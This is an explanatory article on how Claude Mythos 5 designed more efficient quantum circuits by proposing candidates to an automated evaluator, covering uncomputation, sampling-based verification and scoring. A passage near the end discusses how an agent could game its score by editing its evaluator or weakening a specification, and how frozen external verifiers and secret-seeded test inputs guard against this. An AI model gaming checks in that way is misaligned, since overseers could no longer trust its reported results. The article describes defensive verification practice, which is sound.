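# How Claude Mythos 5 Designed Quantum Circuits by Proposing and Testing Them (October 2026)

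## The October 2026 experiment and the quantum terms it uses

In October 2026, four researchers at Harvard University and the AI company Anthropic reported that a language model, Claude Mythos 5, had designed quantum circuits that use fewer resources than the best published ones. A quantum circuit is a fixed list of operations on a quantum computer's memory. Andi Gu, of Harvard's physics department, led the work as part of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored the project, and Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard collaborated on it. Lukin is also at the quantum computing company QuEra. The preprint is dated 15 October, and Anthropic's post about it is dated 16 October. The group published its code in a repository called "uncompute".

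*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on eight design tasks. In seven of them, the new circuits use fewer qubits (the units of quantum memory) and fewer Toffoli gates, the operation that accounts for much of the computing resources a circuit needs. In the eighth, the search produced a new architecture for modular inversion, a kind of division, with a better trade-off between gates and qubits. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) puts some of the gains at an order of magnitude or more. All of these figures were calculated in software. *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026) points out that the work consists of circuit designs and resource estimates, and that nobody has yet tested them on quantum hardware.

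Researchers write a specification, a plain-language description of what the circuit must compute and how accurately. The model responds with a candidate, a circuit design written as a Python program. A separate program, the evaluator, tests whether the candidate works and measures the resources it uses. The model then receives the errors and the score, changes the design and submits it again. One such search, for the elliptic-curve task, ran for 53 hours, according to *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026).

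Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, describing it as the same underlying model as its generally available Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas and access limited to a small group of partners. Newer versions had followed by November, starting with the one announced that September in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

### The eight tasks

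The tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Gu and his co-authors chose building blocks rather than whole applications because a small set of such routines accounts for most of the resources that many practical quantum algorithms use, so making one routine more efficient benefits every algorithm that calls it.

- Elliptic-curve point addition (number theory) combines two points on a curve into a third. Quantum algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem, on whose difficulty part of today's cryptography rests, need this operation. Most of its cost lies in modular inversion, which finds a reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1.
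- The Reed–Solomon decoder (optimization) finds and corrects errors in data protected by a Reed–Solomon code, the type of code found in QR codes. Here it serves as a part of DQI, or decoded quantum interferometry, an algorithm that recasts an optimization problem as a decoding problem.
- The Hermitian-code decoder does the same job for another family of error-correcting codes. Křelina, in *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, singles it out as one of the most striking results.
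- The tasks from chemistry, quantum simulation and numerical computation belong to the same broad class of routine: they evaluate an ordinary function, one that a classical computer could also evaluate, on quantum data. Simulations need numerical functions of this sort. Quantum read-only memory, which loads a table of known values into quantum registers, is another common example of the class.

A programmer could write most of these routines for a laptop without much trouble. Designing quantum circuits for them is harder because physics places two restrictions on quantum programs.

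### Qubits, superposition and phase

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, but before the measurement it can be in a superposition of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The squares of the sizes of α and β, called amplitudes, give the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible bit patterns, and a circuit acts on all the patterns in a single run.

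An amplitude has a phase as well as a size. In the simplest case the phase is just a plus or minus sign. Compare these two states:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Measuring either state immediately gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The minus sign makes a difference if a Hadamard gate, a standard one-qubit operation, is applied before the measurement. The gate always turns the first state into |0⟩ and the second into |1⟩. This happens through interference, in which the amplitudes for one result add up and those for the other cancel.

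Quantum algorithms depend on interference to cancel wrong answers. A stray minus sign on some inputs can disrupt that interference and make a circuit useless even if every output bit is correct, so the evaluator checks phases as well as output values.

### Gates and what they cost

A gate is one operation on one or a few qubits. The NOT gate flips a single qubit. The controlled-NOT flips a target qubit when a second qubit, the control, is 1. The Toffoli gate has two controls and flips its target when both are 1:

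(a, b, t) → (a, b, t ⊕ (a AND b))

The symbol ⊕ means "flip if the next value is 1". The Toffoli gate swaps 110 with 111 and leaves the other six three-bit patterns unchanged. Applying the gate twice restores the original pattern. Toffoli gates can carry out any classical calculation if there are enough spare qubits set to known values, and arithmetic circuits contain thousands or millions of them.

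Toffoli gates are resource-intensive on error-corrected machines because each one requires several T gates. A T gate shifts the phase of |1⟩ by an eighth of a turn. *Halving the cost of quantum addition*, a paper on adder circuits, identifies T gates as the main demand on resources when computing with the surface code, a much-studied method of error correction. Designers usually compare arithmetic circuits by their Toffoli counts and treat the resources used by simpler gates, such as the controlled-NOT, as negligible.

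The second resource is memory. Physical qubits, the actual atoms or superconducting circuits, lose their state easily. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and repair faults as it runs. The number of physical qubits needed depends on the hardware, the error-correcting code and how reliable the result has to be. In a run by the hardware maker Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase, reported in Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), 12 logical qubits took 97 physical ones, about eight each, though the experimenters did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation. The company Iceberg Quantum gives a much higher ratio for larger machines, 150,000 physical qubits for 1,000 logical ones, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work* (2026). At that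 rate, a circuit that uses 100 fewer logical qubits needs 15,000 fewer physical ones.

Logical qubits still fail occasionally, which is another reason to use fewer gates. Křelina reports a record from Quantinuum in October 2026 of five uncorrected errors per million operations. One of the new elliptic-curve circuits has about four million Toffoli gates. Even under the generous assumption that each gate is a single operation, running the circuit once at that error rate would produce about twenty uncorrected errors.

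The experiment's qubit counts all refer to logical qubits, and each is a peak count, meaning the largest number in use at any one time. Sharma and Lau (2026) applied the same method to financial contracts a month later and describe a similar convention in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*. Their peak includes the inputs, the output and all temporary workspace, and the circuit can reuse a qubit that it has properly cleared. They caution that such counts do not estimate running time or the number of physical qubits.

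### No branching

An ordinary program runs one branch or another depending on a value. A quantum circuit cannot do this with a value in superposition, because the value differs from one part of the superposition to another and there is no single branch to run. In the workaround Gu and colleagues describe, the circuit contains the gates for every branch, in a fixed order, and control qubits determine which gates take effect on which inputs. An if-else statement therefore requires the gates for both the "if" part and the "else" part, plus the controls.

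For example, one of the contracts that Sharma and Lau price can end on any of five scheduled dates within a year. A classical program that follows one possible history of the market can stop as soon as the contract ends. The quantum circuit has to handle many histories in the same run, including some in which the contract ends at the first opportunity and others in which it never ends early. It therefore needs gates for all twenty dates on which the contract must be checked, and it calculates the payoff at the end.

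Loops have the same problem. A quantum circuit must repeat a loop enough times for the slowest input it has to handle, whereas a classical loop can stop when its work is done. If the specification permits occasional failures, the designer can leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs would need, as long as the failures stay within the permitted share.

### No erasing

The other restriction is that a circuit cannot simply overwrite or discard an intermediate value. Quantum gates are reversible, which means the state after a gate always determines the state before it, but erasing a value is irreversible. For example, if "a AND b" is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the result alone is not enough to recover them. The Toffoli gate avoids this problem by keeping a and b and putting the answer in a third qubit.

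A calculation of any length produces many such intermediate values, and each of them sits in a work qubit (also called an ancilla), a qubit that holds temporary data and has to return to its starting state, normally 0. Returning it means uncomputation: the circuit runs the earlier operations backwards until the temporary value is gone. For a function f, a clean circuit does exactly this and nothing else:

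|x⟩|y⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩|y ⊕ f(x)⟩|0⟩

The input x is unchanged, the answer has gone into the output register y, and the workspace is back at zero.

A work qubit left dirty can destroy interference even when every output bit is correct. If an input qubit a is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and a second input b is 1, a Hadamard gate on a gives 0 with certainty, as above. But if a Toffoli gate first writes "a AND b" into a work qubit w, then w becomes a copy of a, because b is 1, and the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The two qubits are now entangled, meaning that neither has a state of its own, and a Hadamard gate on a gives 0 only half the time. The Toffoli gate did not change the value of a. The interference disappeared because w still holds the copy. Shukla's *Quantum Oracle Engineering*, a course for programmers, summarizes the remedy as "compute, use, uncompute".

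### A worked example with one work qubit

Suppose a circuit has to flip an output qubit r when three input bits a, b and c are all 1. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit first computes "a AND b" into a work qubit w and then combines w with c.

| Operation | Value in w afterwards | Toffoli gates so far | Qubits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a, b, c and r | not yet in use | 0 | 4 |
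| Compute: Toffoli with controls a and b, target w | a AND b | 1 | 5 |
| Use: Toffoli with controls w and c, target r | a AND b | 2 | 5 |
| Clear: Toffoli with controls a and b, target w | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Release w | free for other work | 3 | 4 |

The circuit uses three Toffoli gates and at most five qubits at a time. One of the gates is used only for cleanup, not to compute the answer.

*Halving the cost of quantum addition* describes a way to clean up with fewer T gates. Its "temporary logical-AND" uses four T gates to store the AND of two qubits, a and b, in a work qubit w, and none to erase it. To erase the AND, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to w and measures it. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever a and b are, so it reveals nothing about them and leaves their superposition intact. If the result is 0, the erasure is complete. If it is 1, every part of the superposition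 in which a and b are both 1 has picked up a minus sign, which the circuit removes with a controlled-Z gate on a and b. This gate needs no T gates. The machine may branch here because a measured result is an ordinary bit. The example then uses two Toffoli gates instead of three, with the same peak of five qubits. Using this method throughout an adder for n-bit numbers reduces the number of T gates from roughly 8n to 4n.

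It also makes a new error possible. A design without the controlled-Z gate produces the right value in r and leaves the work qubit at 0, but half of its runs end with a wrong phase.

Even in this small circuit, if a later part of the calculation needs "a AND b" again, the designer must choose between leaving it in w, which ties up a qubit in the meantime, and clearing it now, which means using another Toffoli gate later. Designers of real circuits face this choice repeatedly. The elliptic-curve design that 林 describes repeats its inner step 533 times, and each repetition takes one of several branches that the circuit must be able to retrace. Recording every branch taken would require hundreds of qubits.

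## Specifying a task and checking that a circuit is correct

Before the first round of a search, the researchers had to prepare the task's specification, a reference function, a blank starting program for Claude to fill in, and the evaluator. Gu and colleagues call the evaluator independent because it is separate from the model, but it is still the group's own tool. As 林 notes, an "OK" in the published results file means that a circuit passed under the group's rules.

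The reference function is an ordinary classical program that gives the right answer for any chosen input. For elliptic-curve point addition it can be very short. To add the points (x, y) and (a, b), when x and a differ, it computes

λ = (y − b) / (x − a)

x′ = λ² − x − a

y′ = λ(a − x′) − b

where λ is the slope of the line through the two points, (x′, y′) is their sum, and all the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. Take the curve y² = x³ + 3 modulo 7, and add (5, 3) to (2, 2). Here x − a is 3, whose inverse modulo 7 is 5, so λ = 1 × 5 = 5. Then x′ = 25 − 5 − 2 = 18, which is 4 modulo 7, and y′ = 5 × (2 − 4) − 2 = −12, which is 2. The sum is (4, 2).

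### What a specification contains

The point-addition task in the repository requires a complete circuit over a 256-bit prime field, including cleanup. According to 林, a reader can look up the inputs, expected answers, required precision and failure conditions. The evaluator runs each candidate on 100,000 sampled inputs and accepts it if it fails on at most 20.

Sharma and Lau print the full specifications for their financial contracts. One contract's payoff depends on the worst-performing of three assets.

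| | Point addition | Three-asset contract |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two points on a curve over a 256-bit prime field | 300 qubits holding one possible market history: three assets, 20 dates, five bits each |
| Required action | Produce the coordinates of the sum | Add an angle computed from the history to a 22-bit register, whatever that register held before |
| Accuracy | Coordinates are either right or wrong | Angle within 0.00001 radians |
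| Failure budget | 20 of 100,000 samples | Probability of at most 0.00001 of missing that accuracy |

Sharma and Lau also fix the probability of each five-bit input, because a circuit's failure rate depends on how often each input occurs. They don't allow the circuit to introduce phase errors, alter its inputs or leave work qubits dirty.

They measure accuracy against the exact, unrounded payoff formula. A circuit works with whole numbers, so even if it computes its whole-number formula perfectly, its result can differ from the real contract's payoff when a price is very close to a threshold. If the reference function used the same rounding, the evaluator would not detect the difference.

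The failure budget lets the designer leave out work that rarely affects the result. One event in the contract occurs if any asset falls below 70% of its starting price. Of the circuits Sharma and Lau describe for this contract, the one that uses the fewest resources skips the check on the least volatile asset for the first 11 of the 20 dates, since that asset is very unlikely to fall so far so soon. Similarly, the point-addition design that 林 describes uses 533 steps, almost 10% fewer than the 590 that a formal proof gives as the worst case, and it gives wrong answers for the few inputs that need more than 533. Antipov reports that the decoder for the optimization task fails about once in 10,000 runs, which its specification also permits.

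### Why general quantum circuits are hard to test

A full classical simulation has to store every amplitude, which for 40 qubits means about a trillion numbers, or roughly 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for checking a general circuit at about this size. One of the new point-addition circuits uses 935 qubits, so a full simulation would have to store 2⁹³⁵ amplitudes, a number with 282 digits.

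A cleverer method is unlikely to help in general, because deciding whether two arbitrary quantum circuits do the same thing is QMA-complete. Computer scientists expect QMA-complete problems to be out of reach even for quantum computers. The other way to test a large circuit is to run it on a large, working quantum computer, which nobody has yet.

For this reason, as Gu and his co-authors point out, automatic circuit optimizers have mostly relied on rewrite rules, which replace one group of gates with another already proved equivalent. The result is correct by construction, but it is still a variation on the original circuit. Checking the work of a model that can replace the whole algorithm requires a test that works on any design it submits.

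### Following one input at a time

The way out is to restrict the gates. Khattar and colleagues, at Google Quantum AI, use a family of circuits called kickmix, which an earlier group introduced in March 2026 to estimate the cost of breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. A kickmix circuit may contain four kinds of instruction:

- reversible classical gates such as NOT, controlled-NOT and Toffoli, which turn one bit string into another
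- phase gates such as controlled-Z, which leave the bits alone and change the phase when certain bits are 1
- measurements and resets, used for clearing work qubits
- operations on ordinary classical bits, such as the recorded measurement results

None of these turns a single bit string into a lasting superposition of several. A Hadamard gate would, so the family allows it only as part of a measurement. When the input is a single bit string, the simulator therefore needs to store one bit for each qubit, the measurement results and the phase. It picks each random measurement result with a simulated coin toss. According to 林, the evaluator in the Harvard and Anthropic project relies on the same property, tracking one set of bits and a plus or minus sign for each sampled input.

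The work then grows in proportion to the number of gates. On a single processor core, the Google simulator ran a decoder circuit on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds, at about 60 billion gate operations per second. At that speed, simulating four million Toffoli gates on 100,000 inputs would take about seven seconds, plus time for the circuit's other gates. That is fast enough for a model to get feedback many times a day.

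Whole quantum algorithms do not fit this restriction, because they need interference. But the arithmetic, table lookups and decoding inside them often do.

### The three tests

For every sampled input, the evaluator checks that the final bits match the reference function's answer, that the phase is right, and that each work qubit is back at 0. A candidate can produce the right bits and still fail either of the other two checks.

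The earlier example shows how. It flips r when a, b and c are all 1, and keeps "a AND b" in the work qubit w. The table compares four versions of it on random inputs.

| Version | Toffoli gates | Output | Phase | Work qubit | Failing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear w with a third Toffoli gate | 3 | Correct | Correct | 0 | None |
| Leave w as it is | 2 | Correct | Correct | Still 1 when a and b are 1 | 1 in 4 |
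| Measure w, with no correction | 2 | Correct | Wrong when a and b are 1 and the result is 1 | 0 | 1 in 8 |
| Measure w, then correct with controlled-Z | 2 | Correct | Correct | 0 | None |

An evaluator that checked only r would accept all four. It would also rank the second version above the first, even though the second is useless inside a quantum algorithm.

The phase test catches an error that would not show up in a laboratory run on a single input. Multiplying a whole quantum state by −1 changes no measurement result, so someone who ran the third version on a = b = c = 1 would see nothing wrong. The wrong sign can affect results only when the input is a superposition. A simulator stores the sign separately, so the test can compare it with the required sign for each input.

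The Google simulator also penalizes circuits that reset a dirty work qubit to clean it. If the qubit still holds 1 at the reset, the simulator flips the sign at random, so the phase test fails in about half of those runs.

A checking program can also be wrong, and a search will tend to find the mistake because an invalid shortcut usually reduces the resources a circuit needs. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, describe a near miss at the quantum software company Phasecraft. Their first verifier for one task compared the phases that a circuit produced but did not check what the circuit did to the bits, so it would have passed a circuit that skipped its uncomputation and used half the resources. They found the fault before the search began because their procedure requires a new verifier to reject a set of deliberately broken circuits.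 The verifier must also handle a case with a known solution and, where possible, reproduce published results.

### From single inputs to superpositions

Testing individual inputs is enough because quantum circuits are linear: the output for a superposition is the same superposition of the individual outputs. Suppose a circuit takes |x⟩|0⟩ to |x⟩|f(x)⟩ for every input x, with the right sign and clean work qubits. Then it must also take

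Σ αₓ|x⟩|0⟩ → Σ αₓ|x⟩|f(x)⟩

for any amplitudes αₓ. A separate test on superpositions would add nothing.

When some inputs fail, the error in the output depends on how much of the superposition they make up. Let ε be the sum of |αₓ|² over the failing inputs, which is the probability that measuring the input gives one of them. The rest of the state comes out exactly right. The failing part has length √ε in the ideal output, and also in the actual output as long as different inputs still lead to different outputs. The two versions of that part are therefore at most 2√ε apart. They are that far apart when the circuit returns the right bits with the wrong sign for every failing input.

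Khattar and colleagues show that 2√ε also limits how far the probability of any later measurement result can move. For a failure rate of 0.02%, the limit is 2 × √0.0002, or about 2.8 percentage points, which is much larger than the failure rate because of the square root. If an algorithm called the circuit 30 times, with no interference between the calls, up to 0.6% of the superposition could have failed at some point, and the limit would rise to about 15 points. The actual error may be far smaller, but a failure rate that is acceptable for one call may be too high for an algorithm that makes many.

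### What 100,000 samples can establish

If a circuit fails on a fraction p of all inputs, the number of failures in 100,000 random samples follows a binomial distribution. The chance of passing the point-addition test is the chance of getting 20 failures or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(100000, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to 20

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
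| 0.010% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.015% | 15 | 92% |
| 0.020% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.025% | 25 | 19% |
| 0.030% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.040% | 40 | 0.04% |

The cutoff of 20 failures in 100,000 therefore only approximately separates circuits with true failure rates above and below 0.02%. A circuit whose true rate is exactly 0.02% passes only slightly more than half the time, and one with a true rate of 0.03% occasionally passes. If a circuit passes with exactly 20 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 0.029%. If it has no failures, the bound is about 0.003%, because a circuit with that rate would have only a 5% chance of no failures in 100,000, since (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

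These figures are for one test of one circuit, but a search tests many circuits. If the model submitted 20 variants, each with a true rate of 0.03%, and the evaluator drew new samples every time, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. Reusing the same samples creates a different problem, because a search can tune its circuits to those inputs. Crichigno and Flammia report that this happened in ECDSA.fail, a public competition to improve elliptic-curve circuits, and it is one reason they insist on exact checks.

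Khattar and colleagues keep random sampling but make it harder to game. Their verifier computes a digital fingerprint of the submitted circuit file, mixes in a secret value, and uses the result to choose the test inputs. Changing a single byte of the file produces a new set of inputs that a contestant cannot predict. They also require far more than 95% confidence, allowing a circuit above the stated failure rate at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing. By that standard, 102,400 samples without a failure establish only that the rate is below 0.1%. A simpler safeguard for a circuit found by search is to test it again on inputs the search did not use. The public code lets outsiders do this for the Harvard and Anthropic circuits.

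The smaller the allowed failure probability, the more samples it takes to check. To support a limit of 0.00001 with 95% confidence, Sharma and Lau would have needed about 300,000 samples without a failure. They instead calculated the failure probability numerically for the least resource-intensive of their three-asset circuits. The result was about 6 in 100 million, which would take some 48 million failure-free samples to support. They also proved that the circuit computes its whole-number formula correctly for every input. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) goes further and relies on machine-checked proofs, since classical computers can test quantum algorithms only in restricted or small cases.

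### Inputs that random sampling misses

The limit of 2√ε holds only if the test inputs occur with the same probabilities as in the algorithm that will use the circuit. There are about 2⁵¹² pairs of 256-bit points. A circuit could pass its test and still fail on 0.02% of them, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰ pairs. An algorithm that used only those pairs would fail every time.

A milder problem could arise in practice because the first additions in Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for discrete logarithms, act on very few points. In its simplest form, the algorithm begins with one fixed point and adds further fixed points to it, each under the control of a qubit in superposition. The first addition acts on a single point, the second on at most two, and the third on at most four. A circuit that fails on the starting point would fail here even if it rarely fails on random points. Choosing the starting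 point at random makes this about as rare as failures in testing, provided that the failures are not concentrated on the particular points being added.

The choice of test inputs matters even more for the Reed–Solomon decoder. The decoder receives a syndrome, a string computed from the errors in a block of data, and has to recover the errors. In the optimization algorithm, it only receives syndromes produced by a limited number of errors. Most random strings of the same length do not come from so few errors, so a test on random strings would mainly measure how the circuit behaves on inputs it will never receive.

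If a circuit has few enough possible inputs, the evaluator can try them all. One of the Google benchmarks, an inverse square root for simulations of electrons, has 3,133,452 possible inputs. The verifier runs each of them 64 times, to cover different measurement results, and accepts no failures. Full-size point addition has far too many inputs for this approach, but a designer can test the same construction on a tiny curve, where the awkward cases come up often.

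*Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits* (Papa, 2025) checks a circuit that Daniel Litinski published in 2023. Papa rebuilt the circuit in Google's Qualtran software and ran unit tests (short automatic checks of each part) using 12 points at a time from a small teaching curve. Papa found four inconsistencies in steps 2, 5 and 6 of the six-step circuit. For certain inputs, they leave work qubits uncleared or wrongly cleared, although Litinski's diagrams show every work qubit returning to 0.

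The fault in step 2 shows how such errors arise. When the two points are equal, the formula for the slope λ divides by zero, so the circuit copies in a precomputed slope and sets a flag. It later clears the flag by checking whether λ equals the precomputed slope. But two different points can also give that slope, and then the check flips the flag from 0 to 1. On the curve modulo 7 used above, this happens when adding (5, 4) to (2, 2), because λ and the precomputed slope for (2, 2) are both 3.

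Step 5 clears λ by recomputing it from the result, which requires dividing by a − x′. For the same sum, (5, 4) plus (2, 2), this is a division by zero because a and x′ are both 2. Papa offers a proof that this happens only when the two points are equal, but this sum is a counterexample. Papa's repair still works because it erases λ with the precomputed slope, which equals λ in this case.

Both faults in step 6 involve coordinates equal to zero. In one, a flag that marks equal coordinates comes on because two zeros happen to match, and the circuit never turns it off. In the other, the circuit doubles a point whose y-coordinate is 0 and compares the result before finishing the computation.

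For a 256-bit curve, the practical harm is negligible. The chance that a random pair of points triggers the fault in step 2 is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, which is well within the failure budget for point addition. A test with 100,000 random samples would almost certainly miss it. The fault still counts as an error because Litinski intended the circuit to be exact. Papa's study covers only one circuit, but an expert had designed it by hand, and checking only the output would have missed its mistakes because they were in the cleanup. The repairs add one work qubit and 18n − 5 Toffoli gates for n-bit numbers. At 256 bits, that is 4,603 extra gates in a circuit of more than eight million.

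## Scoring a circuit and searching for a better one

Once a candidate passes the correctness tests, the evaluator gives it a score, and lower is better. 林 reports the formula:

score = Toffoli gates × peak qubits

In an invented example, circuit A uses 1,000 Toffoli gates and 50 qubits, so it scores 50,000. Circuit B does the same task with 700 gates and 80 qubits, so it scores 56,000, which is worse. It uses 30% fewer gates but 60% more qubits. Because the score is the product of the two counts, only the percentage changes matter. A 30% cut in gates improves the score as long as the qubit count grows by less than about 43%, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. With 71 qubits, circuit B would have scored 49,700, which is better than circuit A's score.

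Designers can also use the score to decide whether to store a temporary value or recompute it. If recomputing a value later lets circuit A use one fewer qubit at its peak, the score improves as long as the change adds no more than 20 Toffoli gates, because 1,020 × 49 is 49,980, just under the original 50,000. In a point-addition circuit with four million gates and 935 qubits, removing one qubit offsets about 4,300 added gates. Freeing a qubit at any other moment doesn't improve the score, because the formula counts only the peak.

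Google DeepMind's search for quantum programs, which Kohli describes, uses nearly the same formula for most of its problems, with T gates in place of Toffoli gates. One of its circuits simulates a fast particle moving through fusion fuel. The circuit stores the total momentum of 218 electrons in a 42-qubit register, which halves the number of times it has to compute that total. The extra space is worthwhile because the register takes up only about 1% of the circuit's 4,338 qubits. A redesign made a bigger improvement. It used 1.42 times as many T gates in each repeated step but cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, reducing the total number of T gates by a factor of about nine.

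### What the score leaves out

The formula leaves out circuit depth, which is the number of layers of gates that have to run one after another. A circuit with 1,000 Toffoli gates gets the same score whether a machine can run them ten at a time, in 100 layers, or has to run them in 1,000 layers because each gate depends on the result of the one before. The formula also leaves out the simpler gates, so adding controlled-NOT gates to a candidate doesn't change its score.

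In *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) list Toffoli depth, qubit count and Toffoli count among the figures needed to estimate the resources a quantum attack on a cipher would require. They point out that experts have to redo the design work for each of these targets.

林 lists error correction, the scheduling of operations and the connections between qubits as other overheads that the score leaves out. Error correction can be the largest of them. On many proposed machines, each Toffoli gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state" supplied by a separate part of the machine called a factory. Gidney and Fowler, in *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, describe a factory that delivers one such state every 5.5d cycles of error correction, where d is the code distance, which grows with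 the number of faults the code can withstand.

If d is 25, a factory takes about 138 cycles per gate. A single factory would then need about 550 million cycles to supply four million Toffoli gates, or roughly nine minutes at a microsecond per cycle. Ten factories would need less than a minute but ten times the space, and the peak-qubit count doesn't include any factory space.

Counting the factories' space can reverse a ranking. Suppose the factories take up as much space as F logical qubits, and a circuit's score is its Toffoli count times the total space, with lower scores being better. Circuit A then scores 1,000 × (50 + F) and circuit B scores 700 × (80 + F). The scores are equal when F is 20, and B's is lower for any larger F. The table compares the two circuits under several formulas, using invented depths of 500 layers for A and 200 for B.

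| Formula | Circuit A | Circuit B | Better circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates × peak qubits | 50,000 | 56,000 | A |
| Toffoli gates alone | 1,000 | 700 | B |
| Peak qubits alone | 50 | 80 | A |
| Toffoli gates × (peak qubits + 100 for factories) | 150,000 | 126,000 | B |
| Depth × peak qubits | 25,000 | 16,000 | B |

A search optimizes for whichever formula it is given, so each row would lead to different designs. According to 林, Gu and his co-authors say the right score depends on the hardware and the application. For point addition, the group published several designs, some with fewer gates and others with fewer qubits, and did not name one as the best.

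### One round

Each round starts with a fresh Claude session and proceeds as follows.

1. Claude receives the specification and a selection of earlier candidates.
2. It writes and runs code of its own. It can ask the reference function for the right answer on any input, try an idea on small numbers, and delegate parts of the work to subagents, which are further sessions working under its direction.
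3. It submits a Python program that builds the circuit.
4. The evaluator returns either errors or a score.
5. The search software stores the result and selects the candidates that will seed the next round.

A fresh session's only information about earlier attempts is what its prompt contains, so the selection in the last step largely determines where the search goes. Always choosing the lowest score can discard good ideas. For example, circuit B scored worse than circuit A, but a later candidate might keep B's 700 gates and clear some temporary values sooner, reducing the peak from 80 qubits to 64. That candidate would score 44,800 and beat both. A search that had already discarded B would be unlikely to find it.

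The group managed its candidates with OpenEvolve, open-source software that deals with this problem partly through random selection. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) gives the settings another team used for two quantum computing problems. The software picks a "parent" program for the model to improve, sometimes from the best candidates and sometimes at random. It then adds earlier programs to the prompt, including some with top scores, some that differ from the rest, and some that contain reusable patterns. The prompt also states how the verifier calculates the score and which parts of the code the model may edit. Users can change these settings, so other projects may select candidates differently.

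### From FunSearch to an agent that experiments

OpenEvolve is one of a few programs that combine a language model with evolutionary search, in which software changes existing candidates, tests the results and keeps the promising ones. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to change short pieces of code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents FunSearch's successor, a coding agent that pairs language models with automated evaluators. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery* describes OpenEvolve as the open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve.

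Researchers had already applied these programs to quantum circuits. *Quantum State Preparation via Large-Language-Model-Driven Evolution* (2025) used FunSearch to design circuits that approximate the lowest-energy state of a chain of nine qubits. Its score balanced accuracy against complexity, so a simpler circuit could outscore a slightly more accurate one. The Harvard and Anthropic evaluator instead rejects any candidate that misses the accuracy set in the specification, however simple it is.

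In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a standard, human-written formula for simulating a chain of 15 qubits. The model depended heavily on hints from people who knew the problem. When the experimenters varied the advice in the prompts, they found that specific instructions about adjusting parameters accounted for most of the improvement, followed by information about the molecule's structure.

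A basic loop of this type can make quick progress and then stall. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro used one to speed up a piece of code for a programming exercise. The code became 68 times as fast in 15 rounds, which took about half an hour and cost $3, but another 30 rounds over two hours barely improved it. Better search software can reduce the number of attempts. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, for example, needed only 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem of packing 26 circles.

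In the basic loop, the model can test an idea only by submitting it, and it learns little beyond the score. An agent that can run its own code can investigate a question before choosing a design. For the decoder, Claude ran 403 million simulations to find out how much memory the calculation needs in practice, according to Antipov. The evaluator could not have answered that question, because it only judges finished circuits. For point addition, Claude's first rules worked only in small cases, and it turned to algebra to find a general one. Without experiments, a rule that fails on large numbers would have produced a failed candidate and little information about why it failed.

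The same freedom creates a risk, because an agent that can edit its own evaluator could get a low score without designing a better circuit. The agents in Google DeepMind's project can change any file in their workspace, so they could make a problem easier by weakening the theorem they have to prove or by altering a definition. Kohli explains that a verifier outside the workspace prevents this by comparing every submission with a frozen copy of the specification.

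### Searches that make small changes

Conventional circuit optimizers use rewrite rules that each make a small change. One simple rule deletes two identical Toffoli gates in a row, since the second undoes the first. Long sequences of such rules can shrink a circuit considerably.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) suggests how far this approach can go on familiar circuits. A language model writes programs that tune an algebraic optimizer, and the only score is the number of T gates. On a benchmark circuit with 351 qubits, the method reduced the count from 1,019 to 631. The best earlier result was 639, so the improvement over it was about 1.3%. On most of the other benchmarks, the method only matched the earlier record. Some of those records may be close to the best possible.

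Rewrite rules also cannot use a failure budget. The 533-step point-addition design is not equivalent to a 590-step version that never fails, so no sequence of equivalence-preserving rewrites can turn one into the other. Rewrite rules could in principle replace the algorithm inside a circuit with a different one, but this would take a very long sequence of rules, most of which would save nothing.

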